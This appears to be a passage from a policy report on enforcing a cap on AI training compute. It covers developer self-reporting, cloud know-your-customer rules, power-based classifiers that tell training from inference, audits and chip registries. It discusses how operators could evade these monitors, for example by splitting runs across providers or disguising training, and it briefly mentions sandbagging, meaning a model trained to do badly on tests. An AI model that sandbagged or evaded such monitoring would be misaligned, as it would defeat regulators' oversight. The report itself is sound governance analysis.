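Both sets of rules exempt abandoned runs if they contribute only lessons for the researchers. This makes sense for the EU, which regulates models that reach its market. Under a cap, however, a developer could train past the limit, keep the parameters and describe the run as a failed experiment. The limit would have to apply to each run as it happened, whatever the developer later did with the result.

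### Estimating compute from the finished model

An authority can also estimate training compute without using the developer's figures, by testing the model. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's errors in predicting unseen text fall smoothly as developers use more compute, data and parameters. These errors help predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority measure a model's benchmark scores, compare them with those of models whose compute it knows, and investigate any model that did unusually well for its declared compute.

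The authority could estimate a model's training compute by comparing its performance with that of earlier models whose compute is known. This needs no access to the developer's data centre, and it could reveal an undeclared run if the developer released the resulting model. However, algorithms improve, so newer models need less compute to perform equally well. At the yearly gain of 2.5 times that Aguirre cites for image recognition, a comparison with two-year-old models would overestimate a new model's compute about sixfold. The authority could compare with newer models instead, but only if it had reliable compute figures for them. It also couldn't use this method to distinguish a developer with a secret, much better algorithm from one that had hidden most of its compute.

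Post-training also makes it harder to estimate compute from test scores. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Averages over many tasks follow compute more closely than any single score does, though the relationship is still weak for post-training. A developer could also hide compute by teaching a model to do badly on tests, which researchers call "sandbagging".

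The method does not work on a model that its developer keeps secret, because the authority has nothing to test. A company or an army could use such a model internally for years.

### Why a developer might tell the truth

Large developers can report accurately if they want to. Compute is expensive, and Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful internal accounts of it. For a company that intends to comply, self-reporting costs little, and it gives the authority early notice of large runs. Audits and penalties can keep such a company careful, and a company that falsifies its accounts also risks being exposed by an employee.

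Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to notify up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If it put its chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected fine would be €60 million, which it might accept in exchange for a lead over its rivals. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but the company could still use it internally.

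Good compliance with the EU's rule would be weak evidence that companies would report honestly under a cap. A developer that reports passing the EU threshold can still sell its model, and may argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties. A developer that reported exceeding a cap would be admitting a violation, so the companies that broke the cap would have the strongest reason to lie.

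Developers' voluntary disclosures are not encouraging. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers rarely reported training compute, and that those who did often failed to explain how they arrived at the figure. They also found that DeepSeek was the only company with a reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as a good example of technical documentation, but even that paper lacks a specific timeline and complete information about the training data.

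The European Commission had the same problem when it estimated the compute of several small models for its guidelines. For one language model, the developer had disclosed 370,000 hours of H100 use but apparently not the utilisation. The Commission assumed 50% and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 20% would have given 2.6 × 10²³, and 60% would have given 7.8 × 10²³. When companies do not publish such figures, outsiders have little against which to check a confidential report. A company may withhold them only to keep secrets from competitors, so its public silence does not prove that it would mislead a regulator.

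Developers' reports alone would not let the authority distinguish a company that trained no large model from one that hid one, because neither would file anything. The authority would need information from someone other than the developer, and if the developer rented its chips, the obvious first source is the cloud company that billed it.

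## What can cloud providers see and report?

Cloud companies rent chips to developers by the hour, so they measure each customer's use to bill for it. These billing records give a regulator usage figures that do not come from the developer. They can show that many customers never rented enough chips to break the cap, but they rarely prove that a customer did break it. They also do not cover computing that a developer does in its own data centres.

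### What a provider already records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they know about their customers:

| Record | Do providers keep it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
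| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by running the work differently, probably more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Only by running the work differently, probably more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | No | – |

Providers also know how they wired the servers together, and therefore which machines could have worked on the same job. They meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

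How much more a provider can see depends on what it rents out. It usually runs a layer of its own software beneath the customer's, but some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software on them. Even then, the provider controls the network and has the billing records.

Providers avoid looking at customers' code and data because customers would not otherwise trust them with trade secrets. Some sell "confidential computing", which uses a protected area of the processor to make such inspection technically impossible. Heim and colleagues regard routine access to customers' code as unacceptable, so their proposals rely on the other records.

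### A worked bill

Suppose a customer rents H100s for three months under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Month | H100s | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,000 | 744 | 1,488,000 |
| February | 4,000 | 672 | 2,688,000 |
| March | 4,000 | 744 | 2,976,000 |
| **Total** | | | **7,152,000** |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill is $14.3 million. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the customer cannot have used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that format. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the cap. At 20%, it is 5.1 × 10²⁴, well under the cap. If the chips ran in an 8-bit format, the maximum doubles to 5.1 × 10²⁵.

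The bill therefore can't show whether this customer complied, but it can rule out a violation by smaller customers. Even at full speed in an 8-bit format, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.4 million H100-hours, or 650 chips for 90 days. The authority could ignore anyone who rented fewer hours than that in total, whatever they used the chips for. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure falls to 65 chips for 90 days, and the authority would have many more customers to examine.

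Estimates of how many chips a training run needs are sensitive to their assumptions. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With the chip's 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s, about 38,000 would be enough for the same duration and utilisation.

A provider can narrow the range by measuring what the chips did. Counters on each chip record how many instructions it executed, and the flow of data to its memory gives another estimate. Power use helps less because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect measurement gives only an upper bound for a single training run, since the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that developing a model can take two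 to four times as much compute as training it. If that held for the customer above, a total of 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply a final run of between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The customer may also have trained nothing, since using the same chips for inference would have produced the same bill. A provider therefore has to tell training from inference before it cuts off customers whose billed compute exceeds the cap, and how reliably anyone can do that is a separate question.

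### Who would be identified, and what would be reported

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Microsoft proposed similar rules for AI, and Egan and Heim worked them out in detail. Their first concern was a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

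In their scheme, a provider would check any customer whose total compute approached a set amount. They suggest starting at the level used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, so that the checks would affect only a handful of developers. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and a general statement of how it would use the chips. It would also identify its "beneficial owners", the people who really control the company or own at least a quarter of it. If the customer planned to sublet the chips, the provider would check the subtenants too.

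Providers would track chip-hours as they accumulated and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few surprises, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team and customers have to request scarce chips in advance. They also expect most customers to stay far below the threshold or go far above it.

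The provider would keep most of this information to itself. It would report a customer to the US Commerce Department only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for instance because it was on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern or would not explain where its money came from. An order for far more compute than the leading models had needed could also count as high-risk.

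Heim and colleagues extended the idea five months later. They proposed applying it to American as well as foreign customers and having providers check what customers declare. If a customer said it was training several small models rather than one large one, for example, the provider would compare this with the pattern of use. The provider could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could also withhold the chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government of a large run.

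The power to cut off a customer matters most for a cap. A provider can cut off access to rented chips at any moment, while a company that has bought its chips keeps them whatever the authority decides. This needs no new technology, since providers already cut off customers who break their terms of service.

A hard cap would need different thresholds, though. A customer that crossed Egan and Heim's threshold could continue after passing the checks, but crossing a hard cap is already a violation, so providers would have to start identifying customers well below it. They would also need to tell the authority about every customer with enough chip-hours to break the cap, since a respectable company with no foreign ties can break it as easily as a suspicious one.

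### The American rule that stayed a proposal

The United States came closest to adopting such a scheme. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, in order to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement that they report foreign customers' largest training runs.

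In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run identification programmes for all foreign customers and report large training runs by foreigners. The department could have made a provider restrict an account or a whole country's access, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the rule would not have let the government stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model.

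The breadth of the identity checks drew criticism. Heim and colleagues cite objections that the checks would do little against hackers, would harm privacy and would make American providers less competitive. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warned that the rules could raise concerns among allies as well as adversaries about privacy and the reach of American law.

The department had not made the rule final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for reports on AI training but left in place Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites Biden's order as a working precedent for KYC. That seems too generous, because the rule was still a proposal while the order was in force and so gave no evidence of what providers would have reported or missed.

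A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further by banning anyone in China or Macau from using export-controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere, where American providers couldn't monitor its use. This is a reason for a government enforcing a cap to keep even customers it distrusts on monitored clouds if possible.

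American customers are a harder legal problem than foreign ones because the emergency powers behind both orders apply to dealings with foreigners. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to get information from American developers, but Heim and colleagues doubt that the act could support continuous monitoring. A cap enforced through cloud companies would probably need new legislation.

The EU's AI Act places its reporting duties on developers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the European Commission could ask cloud companies for data to check developers' reports, but they expect legal difficulties. As a fallback, they propose that developers voluntarily request the records from their provider and submit them as proof of compliance. Honest developers might welcome this, but a developer that had broken a cap would not request its records. Separate EU rules require data centres with at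 least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. These rules cover fairly small sites, since a few hundred H100s would reach that threshold, but the reports don't include information about a data centre's customers.

### Developers that own their chips

Cloud reporting works best when the provider has no interest in the customer's success, but few of the largest developers rent on those terms. Of the four that Heim and colleagues use as examples, Google and Meta ran their own data centres in 2024, while OpenAI rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Each of these providers had a financial stake in the developer renting from it. Cloud bills would therefore cover two of the four developers, and only if a partner's records can be trusted. This is a count of companies rather than chips, but it suggests that independent cloud records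 would cover only a small part of the compute used for the most advanced models.

A large amount of compute is outside cloud providers' view. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a day without generating a cloud bill.

Heim and colleagues would treat such companies as their own providers and require the same records from them. This prevents a company from escaping the rules by calling its use "internal", but the records are then self-reports. A partner's records are not much more reliable, because both companies profit if the model succeeds. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, licences for providers, direct inspections and limits on the partnerships.

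Independent providers have a weaker version of the same problem, since reporting a customer may mean losing it. The history of banking suggests that a legal duty alone won't overcome this. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but Egan and Heim write that compliance was low until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties from the start and rewards for employees who report violations. Compliance also cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for cloud companies should cost far less because it would involve only a few providers and customers, though a very low cap would cover more of them and raise the cost.

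### Providers in other countries

Customers can rent chips in another country as easily as at home. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could see most cloud use only with the help of other governments or by enforcing its law abroad. The United States is better placed because most large cloud companies are American, but their data centres are spread over many jurisdictions with conflicting rules. For example, the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some of the information.

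Sharing these reports might work between allies, but it would be much harder between the United States and China, because each has reason to fear that the other would use them for espionage. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

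A country might also attract cloud business by not requiring providers to report on their customers, as some countries attract business with low taxes. The United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to such countries, but this threat works only while those countries cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. Egan and Heim would rather start with diplomacy. They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them.

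### One customer, several providers

A developer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its compute across several accounts or renting from several companies. Some bank customers have done the same with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so these customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called "structuring" that Congress made a crime in itself.

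Splitting a training run across several accounts is easier to detect when they are all at one provider, which can see all its machines and already looks for customers who pose as several people to get around its terms. When a customer uses several providers, each sees only its own share. Suppose four providers each sell 2.5 million H100-hours to the same developer. At 40% utilisation, each sees about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36% of a 10²⁵ cap, which would not trigger a warning set at 50%. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the cap if it all went into one model.

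Heim and colleagues point out that a customer might train part of a model with one provider and continue with another, so each provider's total could stay below the threshold. One defence is to record the rate of use as well as the total, because the number of chips rented at once would still be typical of a forbidden run. An authority could then use the rate to identify which customers to ask about their other providers.

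The more direct defence is to total the amounts in a shared ledger. Each provider would enter each customer's verified identity and chip-hours, and the authority would investigate when a customer's total approached the cap. However, competitors that exchange information about their customers may be breaking competition law. Egan and Heim take some encouragement from an official statement that American companies may share information about cyber threats, and ask for similar guidance on compute. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A simpler option is for the authority to keep the ledger itself, so that no provider sees another's entries, but the authority would then hold a great deal of commercially sensitive information.

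A ledger can show a customer's total use only if its entries can be linked to that customer. Someone who rents through several shell companies will appear as several small customers, which is why the checks on beneficial owners matter. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would help, but the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. Egan and Heim also proposed spot checks by government investigators, which would be practical if few customers rented on this scale.

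Heim and colleagues think structuring would be difficult even without a ledger, if the threshold is set slightly above the compute used to train existing models. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so to stay under it a developer would have to split the next training run among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to supply even one share.

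This argument is much weaker for a strict cap. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, one share just under the cap takes only about 330 H100s for 90 days, and far more companies could supply that many. The argument also depends on developers continuing to work at the largest scale they can. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a ban on large runs to change that behaviour. Violators would work covertly and might combine sites of, for example, 5,000 chips. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

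Heim and colleagues list structuring across providers as an unsolved problem and call for sustained research on detecting it. Until someone has tested a ledger against customers trying to evade it, an authority should probably set its reporting threshold at a small fraction of the cap. With a threshold of a tenth of a 10²⁵ cap, each of the four providers above would have had to report its customer, and the authority could have added up the bills.

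## Can auditors tell training from other work in a known data centre?

Even if an authority knows where a company keeps its 10,000 H100s and has counted them, it cannot tell whether the company is obeying a cap on training compute, because the chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a model. According to Scher and Thiergart, the company can settle the matter by showing either that its chips are incapable of a large training run or that they were used for something else. Switching the chips off would be simpler, but a cap that allows inference has to work while they are running.

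### How training differs from inference

Workload classification means inferring from power, network or usage data whether chips are training a model. This is possible because training includes two steps that inference lacks, the backward pass and the parameter update that follows it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update makes training especially recognisable. They expect the chip to spend the update mostly moving data to and from memory, which briefly lowers its power use. In a large cluster, the chips also compute together and then pause to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that this cycle repeats about once a second and shows up in the power use of the whole building.

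No single measurement separates training from other work. For example, when a language model processes a long prompt, the chip does a great deal of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches from memory, much as it does in training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 ways of running a model without training it, and in 35% of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Classifiers therefore use several measurements and how they change over time.

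### Tests on honest and dishonest operators

An early test, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), used readings from 3,430 training jobs, which covered ten families of neural network in 26 variants. Given one minute of data on power, temperature and memory use, one classifier identified the right variant 93% of the time if the minute came from the middle of the job, and 82% if it came from the start. The researchers had labelled the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise one. The readings evidently carry a lot of information about a job, but the test included no inference jobs, so it does not show whether the readings can separate training from inference.

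Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Collecting these readings does not slow the work or expose any code or data. The test covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of chip. The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of half-minute windows. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training.

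They then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier to catch it. The classifier always caught training that used a disguise it had been trained on. A real violator would use a new disguise, so the more important results come from those that Rahman and Tajdari held back from the classifier's training. On average, it caught 92% of the training disguised in these ways, but only 59% for one of the simplest disguises and 43% for the hardest, whose designers knew how the classifier worked. When disguised training ran on several chips at once, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. Rahman and Tajdari take this as a sign that large runs are harder to hide, which is plausible, but their largest machine had only eight chips.

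These results apply most directly to cloud customers, who cannot alter the provider's readings. A company that runs its own chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could send false ones. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware. Without it, an authority cannot rely on their method to check developers that own their own data centres.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this problem by using the auditor's own sensor. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. When the operator was honest, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of these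 at least 99% of the time, although it was not trained on them. It detected the fourth, which buried small updates in genuine inference, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for checking for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

This is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought an operator might make training look like inference by slowing it about 20%. But a government would put more effort into a disguise than a few researchers can, and MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in 2026, still describes such indirect methods as difficult to make robust against cheating. The auditor would also need sensors on a great many chips. A single meter for the building would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham modelled a data centre, without measuring a real one, and concluded that a meter outside the operator's control could detect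 training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding such training would be expensive.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, in which inspectors would read the operator's code once, watch the chips run permitted work and record the pattern a sensor picks up. After that they would need only the sensor, and would investigate when the pattern changed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small language model. Without any examples of training to learn from, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

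The method depends on a reference recording that contains no hidden training. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor by running training of their own. They would also have to repeat the recording over several days, because in one check a monitor that used a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

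### What a 5% error means

Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time would overwhelm inspectors if violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs that the operator declares as inference, and ten of them are really forbidden training:

| Classifier | Forbidden jobs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 5% of the time | 9.5 | 500 | 1 in 54 |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 9.9 | 306 | 1 in 32 |
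| Wrong 0.1% of the time | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The middle row assumes that error rates measured on half-minute windows would hold for whole jobs. If inspectors investigated each flagged window separately, they would have far more alarms to check. Ten thousand chips produce 28.8 million windows a day, and a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would flag about 880,000 of them even if nobody was training.

Waiting for repeated flags reduces false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five successive windows looked wrong, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for most of that time. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips would still produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce that number further by combining readings from many chips, since a run that breaks a cap of 10²⁵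 FLOP must use many chips for a long time.

Combining readings does not help when a classifier makes the same mistake on every chip. When Kimpson applied one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own recordings, it labelled all of the prompt-reading as training. A company serving that model would set off false alarms on every chip all day. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to what a classifier will miss. Violators will look for the disguise that works best, so Rahman and Tajdari's 43% matters more for enforcement than their 92%.

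A cap allows training runs below the limit, so an inspector who identifies training still has to find out how much compute went into any one model.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting succeeds when too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Take the company's 10,000 H100s over 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Possible evidence |
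|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 13.0 | Logs, sensors, repeating some of the answers |
| Declared training within the cap | 5.5 | Repeating parts of the run |
| Switched off or under repair | 1.6 | Power readings, inspections |
| Unexplained | 1.5 | – |

The unexplained hours would allow only 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, but 1.07 × 10²⁵, just over the cap, at full speed in an 8-bit format. A cautious authority would therefore ask the company to explain at least another 100,000 chip-hours, to bring the remainder below 1.4 million. It would also carry that remainder forward, since a violator could spread a run over several quarters. Larger companies would have to explain a larger share of their chip-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s would have to explain more than 99% to bring its remainder below 1.4 million.

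To check declared training, auditors can repeat parts of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed this as a way to enforce rules on large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data, settings and random seed needed to repeat each stretch.
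2. The operator enters the run in a register of everything its chips did and keeps the sensitive details encrypted.
3. The auditors pick some stretches to check.
4. A cluster that both sides trust loads the copy from the start of each stretch, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
5. The cluster tells the auditors only whether the two match.

The auditors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If 5% of its stretches were false and the auditors picked 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch.

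A match shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else at the same time. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recompute intermediate results to save memory. A dishonest company could falsely claim this kind of recomputation and use the difference for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses power records to derive an upper bound on such hidden computation, and Kimpson reports that the bound becomes much tighter if auditors can also repeat the declared work.

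Auditors could check inference in the same way, by recomputing some of the answers, but the results do not match exactly even when the company is honest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions prototypes in which about 1% did not match. One participant worried that a company could hide 1% of its output within this margin. Another replied that honest mismatches are scattered over individual tokens, so an answer from an undeclared model would contain far too many mismatches. These are forum claims and may not hold up in a proper trial.

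The trusted cluster is the hardest part to supply. It would handle a company's code and models, and in an agreement between the United States and China, both governments would have to believe that it leaked nothing to the other. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and rated its feasibility as medium.

### Slowing the links between chips

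An authority could make a large training run impractical instead of working out what the chips did. Chips that train a model together on different batches of data have to keep exchanging their proposed changes to the parameters, called gradients, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside.

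One full set of gradients for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending it over a link limited to an illustrative one gigabit a second would take 1.8 hours. For a training run that needed 10,000 such exchanges, the transfers alone would take about two years. A pod serving 100,000 tokens of text a second would send less than one megabyte a second, well within the limit.

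Inspectors could enforce this restriction with specialised networking equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought it could be ready in less than a year and considered it one of the best options if governments needed verification soon. The restriction would hamper some legal work, such as serving images or video, and better methods of training over slow links would make it less effective.

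Whether a single pod could exceed the cap depends on how high the cap is. At 40% utilisation, a pod of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. Under that limit, the pods would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would have to check what each one was doing.

### When training consists mostly of inference

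Reinforcement learning makes both classification and link limits less useful, because most of its compute may go into attempting tasks, which is inference. In a project like AlphaGo Zero, a classifier could correctly label more than 99% of the compute as inference even though the project broke a cap that counts the attempts. Link limits would not stop the attempts either, because each pod could make its own and would only need to send back the results and occasionally receive a new copy of the model.

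Power meters can't show whether a model's answer went to a customer or into a training set. Auditors would need to know who asked for the answer and what happened to it afterwards. Two proposals from November 2026 would have companies keep records of both.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. They would have to verify that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see. Lifland wants the disclosures mainly as a basis for slowing AI development, for instance by limiting AI research to 10% of a company's compute. He argues that if only training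 runs were delayed, algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, and progress would jump when the runs resumed.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records in more detail. A company would log the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, code and datasets, any AI agent that launched the job, and any further jobs the job started. For inference, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output fed into training. It would also keep the transcript unless the customer had a no-retention agreement. The paper counts the attempts in reinforcement learning as internal inference, and includes them in the compute used to improve AI capabilities if they serve that purpose.

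The company would use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs, and might publish the totals every two weeks. In one invented example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. The report would also list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for lying.

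They concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would put companies under great pressure to cheat. Two of their biggest worries are computing done elsewhere and research filed under the wrong heading, which can happen without a deliberate lie. They also admit that they have no clear definition of capabilities research. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is a projection about audits that companies have yet to undergo, so an authority should not treat it as a measured error rate.

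An error of 6% might be acceptable for a rule about shares of compute, but a hard cap limits the absolute amount. If a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport 6% of its chip-hours, that would be about 13 million chip-hours every 90 days, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. This is nearly twice a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than 2% of a cap of 10²⁷. The logs would be more useful to an authority than the published percentages, because they list the jobs that each research job started, so an auditor could add up everything that went into one model.

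### What the auditors would learn

A rival who saw the same logs would learn how a company builds its models. Scher and Thiergart note that code access could reveal a model's architecture and parameters, which in some futures might be among the most sensitive information a government has. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets among the legal risks for companies that agree to slow down. It also describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. The evaluators could then ask about a suspicious job on the spot, but anyone who bribed or hacked one might get the same access.

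Sensors reveal less than logs, but they can still leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered a model's architecture and parameters from the physical signals of chips. Their own classifier worked nearly as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so auditors could use a much slower sensor, which would probably reveal less to a spy.

A national regulator could limit leaks with confidentiality rules and criminal penalties, as governments already do for tax inspectors. Between rival states, those penalties would be a weak deterrent because the inspector's own government may want the secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. They also point out that more access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who reads all the code running on the chips doesn't need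 a classifier, but a government would allow that only if it cared a great deal about the cap.

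## Can sales records and a registry show who holds the chips?

An audit covers only the chips the auditors know about. The company with 10,000 H100s could account for every hour of their use and still break a cap on training compute by using undeclared chips. To rule this out, an authority needs to know how many AI chips exist and who holds them. Records from factories and sellers can show this fairly well for new chips, but they are much less complete for the millions of chips already sold.

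### Counting chips at the factory

Regulators can count AI chips where they are made because so few companies can make the parts. Factories print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. They need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company offers this packaging at a comparable scale or success rate. Three companies make the memory, called high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

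*AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many wafers and how much packaging and high-bandwidth memory the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. An authority could use such figures to check a factory's count of finished chips. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, and a packaging company receives 8 million stacks but reports only 950,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 7.6 million stacks, so the company would have to show that it still had the other 400,000, enough for 50,000 more chips, or had scrapped them. To hide the extra chips, it would need the memory makers to falsify their figures too.

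### From the factory to the data centre

Companies already have commercial reasons to keep most of the records needed to follow a chip from fabrication to installation:

| Step | Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers processed for each customer | Chip factory |
| Testing | Working and faulty chips on each wafer | Factory or testing company |
| Packaging | Processors and memory used, chips finished | Packaging company |
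| First sale | Invoice and delivery note | Chip designer, such as Nvidia |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which server | Server maker |
| Export | Value, origin and destination | Customs offices in both countries |
| Installation | Inventory of servers | Data centre operator |

The records are weakest between the first sale and installation. Chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server maker rather than the company that will use the chips. Installation can take weeks or months more. In one estimate, Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold, which implies that about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. A registry therefore has to track chips in warehouses and server factories as well as in the data centres where they end up.

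### What a registry would record

Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. To be useful for enforcing a cap, each entry would need at least the following:

- **Identity.** The chip's serial number and model, entered by the designer after the final test.
- **First buyer.** The company that took delivery and the people who control it.
- **Transfers.** Every later sale or lease, reported by both parties.
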